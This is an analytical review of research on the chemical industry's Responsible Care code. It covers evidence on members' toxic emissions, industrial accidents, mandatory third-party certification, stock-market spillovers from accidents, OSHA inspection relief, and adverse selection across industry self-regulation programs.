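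The published estimate deserves more weight because it uses more plants and went through a journal's review, but 15.9% is not a precise measure of harm. Both versions provide much better evidence on whether the code helped. Even the most favorable end of the draft's interval is a reduction of only 2%, less than plants achieved in an ordinary year.

In the draft's simple comparison, which adjusted for size, location and other observable differences, members polluted about 24% more per employee than non-members. With the instruments, the gap fell to 5%. Most of the original gap seems to exist because companies that already had trouble reducing pollution were more likely to join, as adverse selection would predict.

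### The average plant and the dirtiest plants

A raw comparison of trends, by contrast, makes Responsible Care look like a success. During the 1990s, average air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at other plants, according to a footnote in the draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger.

A few extremely dirty plants can dominate a raw average, and members owned more of the dirty plants. If a handful of them cleaned up, the members' average would fall steeply even if most members' plants did nothing special. The main estimate counts a 10% cut at a small, clean plant the same as a 10% cut at the dirtiest one in the country. That makes sense for testing whether a code changes what firms typically do, but people who live near the dirtiest plant would care more about the raw total.

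The draft offers some support for this reading. The code's estimated effect was better at plants that had polluted more the year before, perhaps because other members pressed them or showed them what to do. Cleaner plants were more likely to get worse. But the code was associated with a statistically significant reduction in pollution in only 77 of roughly 7,000 yearly observations of members' plants, and with a significant increase in 2,459.

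The researchers also looked for signs that some firms made the effort while others benefited without contributing, as a critical-number model suggests. If large companies such as Dow and DuPont had made most of the effort, the program's effect should have been better at large firms. The researchers found no clear difference by size of firm or plant.

### What could have skewed the results

The most obvious weakness is that companies report their own emissions. Comparing each plant with its own baseline largely removes the effect of a firm consistently reporting more or less than others, but not the effect of a change in reporting. If Responsible Care taught members to find and count releases they had previously missed, their reported pollution would have risen while their real pollution stayed the same, and this improvement in monitoring would have made the code look harmful.

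The inventory also doesn't record how much each plant produces, so both teams used the number of employees as a stand-in. King and Lenox had employee numbers for 1996 and estimated earlier years partly from a ratio that plants report, which compares their production with the previous year's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think this ratio is close to useless. They say that a plant whose output fell by 20% might report it as 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors make a real effect harder to detect.

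Gamper-Rabindran and Finger collected employee numbers for each year, which is better, but the number of employees doesn't measure a plant's output. If a plant that releases 1,000 units of pollution with 100 employees automates and needs only 80 for the same production, its pollution per employee rises from 10 units to 12.5, or 25%, even though it still releases 1,000 units. In their draft, they checked for this by using total pollution instead, and then by dividing pollution by the square of the number of employees. Neither version showed that the code reduced pollution.

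Automation is unlikely to explain the whole increase in the published figures, because total pollution rose by almost exactly as much as pollution per employee. Growth is harder to rule out, because a plant that makes 15% more product with the same staff will probably release more pollution without being any dirtier per tonne of product. Members were expanding in one sense. In the draft's data, the number of member firms rose from 126 in 1988 to 142 in 2001, while the number of plants they owned rose from 804 to 1,199. Buying plants may also have held back the members' company totals in King and Lenox's before-and-after comparison.

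The instruments are also open to doubt. In the Dow example, pressure on other plants makes a company more likely to join, but in the draft's data, companies with more plants in counties that failed federal air standards were, if anything, less likely to join. The neighborhood measures had mixed associations with joining. The approach also assumes that developing a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another plant in the same company. That seems doubtful for large chemical firms, which have central engineering departments. If the assumption is wrong, companies under pressure would have cleaned up all their plants, and the code would look more effective than it was.

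Earlier membership of the association is a much stronger predictor of whether a plant is in the code. Of the plants in the code, 89% belonged to companies that had been in the association in 1988 and 1989, compared with 5% of the plants outside the code. But those companies may have joined the association, a lobbying group, because they expected trouble over pollution. Although the researchers adjusted for each plant's past pollution, they couldn't adjust for future problems that companies anticipated.

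The draft relied even more on whether a company had been a member the year before, which raised a typical plant's chance of membership from 1.7% to 91%. Last year's membership is subject to the same selection as this year's, so it does little to solve the problem. Reassuringly, the estimate stayed at 5% without it. The instruments also produced compatible estimates in a standard test, but instruments that are all wrong in the same direction would pass that test too.

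Both comparisons also miss any benefit to non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reply that members, who met regularly to share methods, should have gained more from new ideas than non-members did. That is reasonable for technical knowledge but doesn't cover members' pressure on their suppliers and distributors. Nash suggests testing for that pressure by comparing distributors that handle members' chemicals with distributors that handle only other firms' products.

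The code covered more than toxic releases. After Bhopal, plant managers may have put preventing accidents ahead of reducing routine pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examine accidents separately in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. Nash notes that King and Lenox did not try to measure community relations or the oversight of distributors, where interviews had found the most consistent changes.

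None of these problems is likely to hide a large reduction in pollution, because the errors in reporting, the growth in output or the benefits to outsiders would have to be large and consistently favor non-members in the comparison. But they could quite easily make a small benefit look like a small harm, or the reverse.

### The association's reply

The association was already defending the program's approach to laggards before either study came out. At a forum covered by MIT News (1998), its representative, Doyle, said that the association had tried to help them and that a few had left, but that "we saw monumental changes in others". Doyle conceded that the program wasn't perfect. Doyle's account and King and Lenox's findings could both be right, because a few members could improve dramatically without changing the average.

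In 2002 Lenox presented further research and called the results "a black eye for the chemical industry". Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, replied in an email to the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Duke, where Lenox then taught. In the published remarks, Yosie did not dispute the emissions figures but said the program had changed significantly during 2002. Yosie said a modern management system had replaced the old codes of practice, and members now had to follow a security program with third-party verification. The association, Yosie added, was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously as it tried to improve compliance. A spokesperson for Georgia-Pacific, a member company, told the paper that the firm believed in the program's goals but could not give specifics about its compliance.

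The reply is partly right. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, when the board first set a deadline for putting the code into practice, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's end in 2001, so neither study can show how the rebuilt program performed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also limit their warning to codes that resemble the pre-2002 version. But the reply doesn't defend the original program, which the industry had presented as a success for more than a decade. It also doesn't explain why the tighter oversight that began in 1996 made no visible difference. The draft's estimates for 1999 to 2001 are as unfavorable as those for the program's first years.

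As another part of the rebuilding, the association published each company's results, which let outsiders compare members. At a workshop summarized in *Moving Beyond Compliance* (Gilbert, 2007), Yosie said that the association had published all its members' performance on a set of measures since May 2004, and that this gave companies a good incentive because "the whole world is watching".

The American Chemistry Council's headline figures are still totals for its own members. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports a 2% increase in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and notes that 14% more facilities were reporting them. Its *Protecting the Environment* reports a 6% decrease from 2017 to 2023. Neither document compares its figure with chemical plants outside the program, and the council says that it does not independently verify the data.

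## Accidents, and what changed when outside certification became mandatory

The industry created Responsible Care in response to Bhopal, so accidents may be a fairer test of it than routine pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimates that membership cut accidents at members' plants by 69%, the most favorable result in the research on the code. The estimate is fragile, though, and other researchers who applied much the same method to later years did not find the effect.

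After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that drilling companies set up a self-regulatory program modeled on the chemical industry's Responsible Care. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, there was no evidence at the time that Responsible Care or any similar program prevented accidents.

### How a higher accident rate became a lower one

The two researchers combined membership lists and emissions data with accident records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Their data cover 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and found 304 in 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year).

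In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, while other plants had 1.12. Fatal accidents were also more common at members' plants, at 0.57 against 0.41.

Members' plants may simply have been larger or more dangerous. The researchers adjusted for number of employees, union status, pollution intensity, past safety inspections and fines, and neighborhood makeup. To account for differences they couldn't measure, they used a bivariate probit model, which estimates two equations together, one for whether a plant's owner joins the code and one for whether the plant has an accident. The model allows the unmeasured influences on joining to be correlated with the unmeasured influences on accidents. The correlation was positive, meaning that firms that were unusually likely to join also had unusually many accidents, which is consistent with adverse selection.

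Once the model allows for this, members' plants come out at 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year inside the code and 4.31 outside it. The estimated effect is

1.32 − 4.31 = −2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year.

The favorable result therefore depends on the 4.31, which is a model's estimate rather than an observed rate and is nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. It implies that the code prevented about 237 accidents at plants that had only about 126. That could be true if members ran far more hazardous processes than the adjustments capture, but it is a lot to infer from a model.

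A second estimate makes the size of the effect harder to believe. The researchers looked separately at accidents that involved leaks, high pressure, fires or explosions, or a breach of safety rules related to the code. The estimated rate of these accidents at members' plants fell from 6.70 per 100 plants a year outside the code to 0.95 under it. But the estimated rate for accidents of all kinds, which include these, was only 4.31 outside the code, so at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

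Both effects are imprecise and statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Averaged over all plants, members and non-members, the estimated effect is 1.8 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 fewer to a slight increase. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents, of which there were 110.

Their published article adds a simpler method, which matches members' plants with non-members' plants that looked equally likely to be in the code. This method gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate of 2.99. Matching can't allow for unmeasured differences, so the gap suggests how much the main estimate depends on allowing for them.

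The researchers estimate savings of $180 million to $800 million a year, assuming each accident causes $26 million of property damage. The low figure comes from the matching estimate and the high figure from the main one. Even the low figure may be too high, since some of the accidents were falls and amputations, which damage little property.

### An instrument that changed direction

The main estimate also needs an instrumental variable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic releases that were "hazardous air pollutants", a category in federal law. Plants that emit these pollutants have to install strict controls whether or not they belong to the code. A firm with a high share would therefore spend little extra to meet the code's pollution requirements, and would get good publicity from joining. In their data, firms with higher shares were more likely to be members.

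The researchers argue that the share has no other connection with accidents. The controls absorb or burn fumes before they leave the plant, while accident prevention means fitting guards and watching for pressure build-up. Different agencies enforce the two sets of rules. Less exposure to toxic fumes might make workers healthier, but the benefit would take years to appear and wouldn't show up in a count of accidents.

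These are good reasons to think the controls don't prevent accidents. But the share also reflects what a company makes. If firms with high shares ran processes less likely to explode, the code's estimated effect would include that difference. The adjustment for pollution intensity probably removes only part of this problem.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used the same share for 1995 to 2010 but expected it to have the opposite effect, because a firm already paying for controls wouldn't want the expense of another program. In that draft, the share had no statistically significant relationship with membership. *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017) reports, in an appendix with a smaller sample, that firms with higher shares were less likely to be members, although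 the strength of the relationship varied between models. Both explanations of how the instrument affects membership are plausible and have some supporting data, so the instrument is a poor basis for a claim as large as 69%.

Li and colleagues also reran the accident model, with small changes, on their later data. Membership was associated with slightly more accidents, but the effect was not significant. The 2017 appendix splits the period in two. Membership was associated with more accidents from 1995 to 2004 and fewer from 2005 to 2010. Only the second estimate was significant at the 10% level, and the effect over the whole period was not significant.

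Li and colleagues suggest that the code may have helped only in its early years, or that other firms later caught up. Catching up is plausible because OSHA issued a process safety standard in 1992 that applied to members and non-members alike. If other firms did catch up, the code gave members a head start of a few years. The original result may instead be partly an artifact of the sample and the instrument. Running one model separately on the early 1990s and the late 1990s would decide between these explanations, but nobody has published that comparison, though the two data sets overlap from 1995 to 2001.

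### Why safety might respond when pollution did not

If the code did reduce accidents, that needs explaining, because the same companies did not cut their pollution faster than non-members. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the code drew senior managers' attention to safety through annual reports that chief executives signed and meetings where leading firms pressed laggards. Plants also had to audit their own safety, which could uncover problems that workers were afraid to raise. In a survey at the drilling contractor Transocean weeks before the 2010 Gulf blowout, 46% of the crew members who responded felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

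The signatures and meetings also covered pollution, so attention alone can't explain the difference. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain it by financial incentives. A company that avoids an accident avoids lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. It can often do so by reorganizing work, and workers have good reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting toxic releases usually requires new equipment, and a company might get no return on that spending if no rule limited the Toxics Release Inventory chemicals involved. The researchers conclude that codes work best as a complement to regulation, since the law helps determine which of a code's goals are worth pursuing for a firm.

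This is a sensible account, and it fits the idea that a code works when complying is profitable. Firms may have needed the code even to take profitable precautions, because managers overlook things and the code served as a reminder. But the evidence for this account comes from comparing one uncertain result on accidents with a firmer one on pollution. A more direct test would be whether members cut their releases of tightly regulated chemicals faster than non-members did, and their releases of unregulated ones no faster.

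### The 2005 requirement as a test

Studies of membership have to account for why some firms joined and others didn't. The certification requirement avoids part of that problem because the association imposed it on every member at once, and most of them had joined years earlier for other reasons.

People outside the industry had reason to want mandatory certification. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organization, telephoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about their policies, which the code required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, after the association had introduced peer reviews, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information.

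Under the new rule, accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years. It could choose a certificate for Responsible Care alone or one that also covered ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard.

Researchers studied the change using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at non-members' plants after 2005 from the change at members' plants over the same period. This removes any lasting gap between the two groups and the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as an industry-wide recession.

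### Emissions after certification

A December 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of average. Before 2005, members' plants released an average of about 190,000 pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, compared with about 98,000 for other plants. From 2005, the averages were about 120,000 and 80,000. The unrounded averages show that members' plants cut their annual releases by roughly 58,000 pounds more than other plants did, a highly statistically significant difference.

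A few very large plants dominate those averages. When the researchers weighted each plant's percentage change equally, releases fell by about 46% at members' plants and 50% at the others, which was not a significant difference. They then compared each plant with its own earlier record, adjusting for inspections and other influences, and estimated that certification raised releases by about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 12% cut to a 26% increase. The draft's results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit at the typical plant, but not a large one.

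There is some sign of improvement late in the study period. Compared with 2005, members' releases in 2009 and 2010 were about 20% lower, relative to non-members', than the overall trend would predict. Certification may have taken years to work, or the recession may have reduced demand for members' products more than for other firms'. The draft measures releases in pounds and has no data on output, so it can't separate the two explanations.

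Instrumental-variable estimates did little to show how certification affected releases. One version of the model implied that certification cut releases in 2005 by 7.1 million pounds per plant, but the average member's plant released only about 162,000 pounds a year. Another version, which used percentage changes, had a margin of error so wide that the result was consistent with almost any effect.

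Vidovic and colleagues (2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. The result held across models with different assumptions about why firms join. In a 2014 draft, Li and colleagues had cited an earlier version of the paper, presented in 2013, as evidence that certification reduced emissions. They used it to argue that certification helps where a code is failing, as with pollution, and adds little where the code already works, as with safety. The published result removes the support for the claim that certification helps where a code is failing.

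### Accidents after certification

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Allowing for firms' choice to join the code did not change this result. Estimates in the appendix pointed toward fewer injuries and hospitalizations, but they weren't significant either.

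Serious accidents are so rare that this result is much less informative than the one on emissions. Even in the 2014 draft, which used a larger sample of 1,460 plants, Li and colleagues had only 150 accidents, 55 of them at members' plants. Members had 32 accidents in the ten years before certification and 23 in the six years after it began, a rise from 3.2 a year to 3.8 that one bad year could produce. Accidents at non-members' plants went from 5.9 a year to 6.0.

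The draft's main estimate of certification's effect is 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members' plants averaged 0.81 over the whole period, so the interval includes the possibility that certification cut their accidents by half. The only significant reduction was in 2009, and it arises because members' plants had no accidents that year. They also had none in 2004, before certification was required, and had five in 2010.

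The researchers also had membership lists only up to 2001 and certification records only from 2005. They report that the association refused to say who belonged in between, despite repeated calls and emails. They assumed that firms on both lists had stayed in, and they excluded firms that had left from the data for the later years. If the prospect of an audit drove out some of the worst performers, their departure would have benefited the code, but this comparison can't detect that benefit.

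### Why an audit might change little

Timing is one possible reason for the weak results. The process began in 2004 and some firms didn't finish until the end of 2007, but both studies count every member as certified from 2005. If some members improved before then, or only later, the studies would understate the effect. But early improvement should have opened a gap between the two groups before 2005, and in Vidovic and colleagues' draft the groups' average emissions moved in parallel until 2008.

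What the auditors examined is probably more important. They certified management systems, and although a company also had to show progress toward its goals, a plant could pass and keep polluting as much as its competitors. ISO 14001 also certifies management systems, yet the certified plants that Potoski and Prakash studied cut their emissions more than others. But those plants had volunteered, perhaps because they already meant to improve. The chemical association required certification of all its members, willing or not, so its experience may better show what this kind of audit does by itself.

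Certified companies also typically choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Randomized experiments in other settings have tested how much this matters. The Responsible Care studies can't test it because they have no data on what the auditors found. Emissions data alone can't distinguish a lenient audit from a strict one that checked the wrong things.

Even a strict audit only makes it more likely that somebody notices a firm breaking the code, which matters little if the penalty is too small. Certification helped somewhat here because the association listed each company's certification status on its website, where customers and campaigners could see it, though it is unclear whether enough of them looked.

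For accidents, Li and colleagues offer a more favorable explanation. Safety precautions cost little compared with the accidents they prevent, so firms inside and outside the code may already have been taking them, leaving auditors little to improve. That explanation is hard to apply to emissions, because Vidovic and colleagues' draft found, as earlier studies had, that members' plants still polluted more than other plants after 2005.

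No later study appears to have compared Responsible Care's members with non-members after certification. In the most relevant recent work, *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, Zhang and Khanna (2024) study the EPA's 33/50 program and argue that a voluntary program's success depends on public pressure on both participants and non-participants. In a summary from Penn State, Zhang says that closer public scrutiny leaves fewer participants free riding on a program's reputation, so the program lowers emissions more. If that also holds for Responsible Care, publishing each plant's results might do more than certifying its procedures.

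### The association's current figures

The American Chemistry Council itself reports steady progress on safety. The table shows changes since 2017 among member companies, taken from its *Responsible Care Safety and Sustainability By The Numbers* (2024), *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers* (2025), and *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026).

| Measure | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
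|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious class of process safety events (Tier 1) | −19% | −22% | −24% |
| Employee injury rate | −17% | −24% | −26% |
| Contractor injury rate | −11% | −6% | −11% |
| Distribution incidents | −25% | −35% | −26% |

The first two rows improve with each edition, and according to the 2026 edition, the employee rate has reached a record low three years running. The last row is less steady. Distribution incidents went from 35% below the 2017 level to 26% below it between the two latest editions, a rise of about 14% if the baseline and the membership stayed the same. The council also counts more than 2,000 outside audits at members' plants since 2004, which measures effort rather than results.

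Figures like these can show whether members are getting safer, which may be nearly all that a company's own workers and neighbors care about. But members report these figures themselves, as they do the council's pollution totals, and the figures include no comparison with similar plants outside the program, so they can't show that the code caused any improvement. Without such a comparison, the steep fall in emissions at the typical member's plant after 2005 could have been credited to the code, even though plants outside it matched that fall.

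Injury rates may not reveal much about the risk of another Bhopal, either. Elliott (2007) argues that a safety system's effects on everyday injuries and on catastrophic failures need separate study, because a plant might be good at preventing one and not the other. The process safety figures come closer to measuring the danger of a disaster, but most of the events they count are minor. The American Chemistry Council scores each Tier 1 event for severity from 0 to 135, and 88% of those in the 2026 edition scored 3 or less. The total could therefore fall almost entirely because there were fewer small leaks, with no change in the rare events that the code was meant to prevent.

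## What firms gained from membership: share prices and inspections

Joining a code can benefit a company financially even if it runs its plants exactly as before. Much of the cost of an accident or pollution scandal comes from how others react: investors sell the company's shares, insurers raise its premiums, inspectors visit and legislators write new rules. Membership saves the company money if it reassures these people. That could explain why companies stayed in Responsible Care through the 1990s, although its members cleaned up no faster than other firms. Researchers have looked for such gains in chemical companies' share prices and in government safety inspections.

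### Measuring the damage to other firms

One company's accident or pollution can cost its competitors money. After Bhopal, a broker complained that the disaster had given insurers "an excuse to say no" to any business that involved chemicals, even harmless ones. Because the US government couldn't tell which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

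Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this damage through share prices. They followed 735 listed firms with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000 and searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks. They found 359 possible accidents and kept 92, each of which had injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other important news about the company, such as a change of leadership. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

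For each accident, they calculated how far every other firm's shares departed from their expected path over the next five days:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* and *b* describe how the firm's shares had moved with the stock market over roughly the previous year. Suppose *a* is zero and the shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market rises 1% and the shares rise only 0.1%, the abnormal return is 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1%.

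The companies that had the accidents lost an average of 1.01% of their value, so investors noticed. Other firms that owned a plant in the same line of business also lost value. Their average loss per accident was about 0.3% before Bhopal and about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care. A 1.1% loss is $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible.

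The rise after Bhopal is less certain than the later fall. The data consist of 30,751 pairs, each pairing one accident with one other firm. Only 4% of the pairs date from before Bhopal, and these probably represent a handful of accidents. Another 17% or so date from between Bhopal and the code, and these represent perhaps 15 or 20 accidents.

The pairs also contain less information than their number suggests. If chemical shares fell for an unrelated reason just after an accident, hundreds of pairs would show a loss at once. The paper describes no correction for this, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

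Barnett and King's models explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in abnormal returns. The results could still be right, because share prices respond to a great deal of news besides accidents at other companies. But five-day returns typically varied by almost 10 percentage points, and the effect of the code is about one point, so a fairly small change in something else around 1990 could have produced it.

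### Whose accidents stopped hurting

A general fall in harm after 1989 could have many causes, so Barnett and King checked which accidents had become less harmful. Outside the Responsible Care years, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other firms 0.81 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member, after adjustments for deaths, injuries and the size of the company at fault. Under the code, the comparison moved by 1.08 points in the members' favor:

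−0.81 + 1.08 = +0.27

After 1989, a member's accident did slightly less harm to other firms than a non-member's. With this difference included in the model, the remaining improvement was no longer statistically significant, so most of the gain seems to have come from the reduced harm of accidents at member companies.

Members were no better protected than non-members from other companies' accidents, whether or not the company at fault belonged to the code. Barnett and King compare the code to a wall that holds in the damage from a firm's own accidents but doesn't keep out the damage from other firms' accidents.

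This counts against the idea that investors treated membership as a mark of quality. If they had, a member's shares should have held up better when another company had an explosion. According to Barnett and King, outsiders can rely on membership as a mark of quality only if joining is worthwhile for good performers but not for poor ones, somebody credible checks compliance, and outsiders can reward or punish individual firms. In the 1990s Responsible Care neither screened out poor performers nor required outside certification.

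However, the finding that members' accidents used to be more harmful depends on very few accidents at non-members. The averages in the paper imply that only about 4% or 5% of the pairs involve a non-member's accident before 1990, so one or two unusual weeks on the stock market could have produced much of the difference.

It is also unclear whether the code helped the company that had the accident. Its loss was 0.29 points smaller after 1989, but the margin of error runs from about 2 points larger to about 2.6 points smaller.

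### Openness, publicity or forgetting

Barnett and King think openness is the most likely explanation. An accident frightens people partly because it suggests dangers they can't see. A train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, while a small leak at a nuclear waste site can cause alarm because few people understand the site. If neighbors and officials already know what a chemical plant does and how it handles emergencies, they learn less from an accident there. Investors then have less reason to expect lawsuits or new regulations for the whole industry.

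Responsible Care's code on community awareness led companies to give thousands of plant tours, and the association upgraded the emergency center that connects rescue crews with chemical experts. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had."

But Barnett and King did not measure how much members told the public, or whether they disclosed more than non-members. The campaigners who telephoned members' plants in the 1990s got few full answers.

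Better public relations might have had the same effect. The association spent millions of dollars on advertising to make the industry seem more human. But industry-wide advertising should have softened the reaction to every firm's accidents, and the improvement was concentrated among members. That favors an explanation specific to members, though not necessarily openness. For example, helping members handle reporters after an explosion could produce the same pattern without revealing anything useful about their plants.

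Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the change. They added the number of days since the disaster to their model, first directly and then on a scale that assumes memory fades quickly at first and slowly later. Neither version had a statistically significant effect. Fading memory also doesn't obviously explain why members' accidents in particular became less harmful.

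Forgetting could still explain the result if members' accidents were stronger reminders of Bhopal in the late 1980s than other firms' accidents. They may have been, because members were larger and better known. The reaction to members' accidents would then have had further to fall as the memory faded. The model adjusts for the size of the company at fault, but it treats the effect of size as constant over the 21 years. The test therefore makes forgetting a less likely explanation but does not rule out this version of it.

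Investors might also have been right to worry less. If the code made members safer, as one disputed study of accidents suggests, an explosion at a member's plant would have been a weaker sign of trouble across the industry. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they can't show whether the calmer reaction was justified.

Barnett and King argue that critics have judged codes by the wrong standard. They think Responsible Care may have worked by improving relations with the public, even though it didn't improve its members' environmental performance. That is a fair account of why companies might value a code. But if a code reassures people who live beside a chemical plant without reducing the danger, they may be worse off than with no code at all.

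### Gains that non-members shared

If a member's accident does less harm to other companies, those companies benefit even if they haven't joined. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, asked why a code survives when firms can free ride on it. Firms may take part because members get something that outsiders don't, or because they want to sustain a program that helps the whole industry. Ten years of data on chemical firms fit the second explanation better.

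The two studies agree, then, that much of the gain was not reserved for members, which weakens the threat of expulsion.

It also leaves unclear why companies stayed. Barnett and King mention one possible reason. Chemical companies are each other's best customers, so a large company can press its suppliers to take part, and a supplier that refuses may lose the business. The evidence for this is a few anecdotes.

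The whole industry would also benefit from fewer new laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond when firms adopt voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

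Those experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a program, not whether a legislature dropped a bill. Still, they suggest why an association might want its worst performers to join the code. A program with weak requirements that covers an entire industry may do more to discourage a new law than a strict one that covers half.

### Fewer planned inspections

OSHA's workplace safety inspectors may also have gone easier on plants in Responsible Care than on other plants. Li and Khanna (2018) examined this in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* They looked at a plant's overall chance of an inspection, the chance that an inspection was planned, and how intensive the planned inspections were.

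Planned inspections are the best test of whether OSHA favors members. OSHA makes other visits in response to events such as accidents or workers' complaints, so a safe plant will have fewer of them. Planned inspections don't depend on how the plant is performing at the time, so if members get fewer, OSHA is probably treating them differently.

Li and Khanna found strong evidence that members had fewer planned inspections, and weaker evidence that those inspections were more lenient. Members' overall chance of an inspection was no lower. The researchers still conclude that members received significantly less attention from the regulator, because planned inspections are more stringent than other kinds.

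Companies that inspectors visit often might join a code in the hope of relief, which would confuse cause and effect. Li and Khanna (2016) addressed this with a control function in *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, a conference version of the study. This method first models which firms join, then includes the unexplained part of that decision in the model of inspections. The results were the same for planned inspections and for the overall chance of an inspection.

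If members' planned OSHA inspections really fell while their total inspections did not, members had more visits prompted by an accident or complaint, unless the fall was too small to show up in the total. Suppose OSHA makes 100 visits to non-members' plants, 50 of them planned, and 100 visits to a similar group of members' plants, 35 of them planned. Accidents or complaints then prompted 50 of the visits to non-members and 65 of the visits to members. Inspectors would still have reached a dangerous plant, but more often after somebody was hurt.

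Part of the gap may come from OSHA's own Voluntary Protection Programs rather than from Responsible Care. These programs are for employers with good safety systems, and OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* exempts participating worksites from planned inspections. If companies in Responsible Care were more likely to enter their plants in these programs, that would have reduced their planned inspections.

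Lighter inspection can also be sensible. *Coming Clean…and Cleaning Up?*, a study of programs in which firms monitor their own legal compliance, found that self-policing was associated with better compliance records afterwards. If a plant reliably checks itself, a regulator with few inspectors does well to send them elsewhere. Before certification became mandatory, Responsible Care gave OSHA little basis for judging whether a plant was doing so.

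The EPA said that companies in its 33/50 program would get no relief from normal enforcement, but its later Performance Track program offered explicit regulatory rewards, as Innes and Sam (2008) point out. A regulator that openly promises rewards can set conditions for them, such as a clean record or an independent audit, whereas companies can benefit without meeting any conditions when inspectors informally give members the benefit of the doubt.

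### What a firm's wish to join reveals

A company's decision to join a code shows only that it expects to benefit overall, so a long membership list does not show that the code is worthwhile. The benefit may be fewer inspections, calmer investors or a weaker law, and the companies that value these most may be the ones with the most to fear from inspectors and the public.

Barnett and King found a hint of this when they modeled which firms joined Responsible Care. The unmeasured traits that made a company more likely to be a member were also associated with larger losses after other companies' accidents. Firms seem to have joined partly because they were exposed to such losses, which isn't evidence of how safely they ran their plants.

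Membership is a better sign of good performance when joining costs poor performers more than good ones. Suppose membership is worth $3 million to any company. If a code requires low emissions and an independent check, a clean company might meet it for $1 million, while a dirty one would have to spend $8 million. Only the clean company would join, so outsiders could infer that a member is clean. If the code required only written procedures that cost either company $1 million, both would join, and outsiders couldn't use membership to tell them apart.

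A firm's refusal to join a code, like a decision to join, is hard to interpret unless you know what the code requires and who checks compliance. A clean firm may stay out of a weak code, and a dirty firm may stay out of a strict one because it can't afford to comply.

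## Comparisons across other codes

Lenox and Nash's *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) examines whether weak codes attract firms with something to hide and strict codes deter them. It compares four trade association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries.

More polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. According to Lenox's summary, the programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who didn't comply, and the less successful ones did not. Responsible Care, which had never expelled a member when the study appeared, attracted the more polluting firms in its industry.

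### Do codes that expel members attract better firms?

Two American trade associations expelled members in the 1990s. The forest and paper association made its Sustainable Forestry Initiative a condition of membership in 1996 and expelled 15 companies, while another 10 resigned and gave the program as a reason. The chemical distributors' association acted more gradually, first suspending several companies in 1992 for missing the deadline for their first self-assessment. All of them later complied and rejoined. Nash reports that the association later expelled a dozen firms, three in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier and nine after it began requiring on-site audits in 1998.

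The association expelled the distributors for refusing to be audited, and Nash reports no expulsions for polluting too much. These expulsions could still have kept out poor performers, since a company that runs its warehouses badly has more reason to refuse an auditor. The association never published the expelled companies' names, so they lost the benefits of membership without public embarrassment.

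Lenox presents the link between expulsion and cleaner members as speculation, and the evidence can't support much more. The sample has thousands of firms but only four programs, which differed in many ways besides expulsion. Textile makers could stay in their association without adopting its code, so adopters had chosen the code itself. They also tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. The textile code called for members to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns, while the distributors' code required members to stop selling to customers whose practices were inconsistent with it. With so few programs, any of these differences could correlate with the results by chance.

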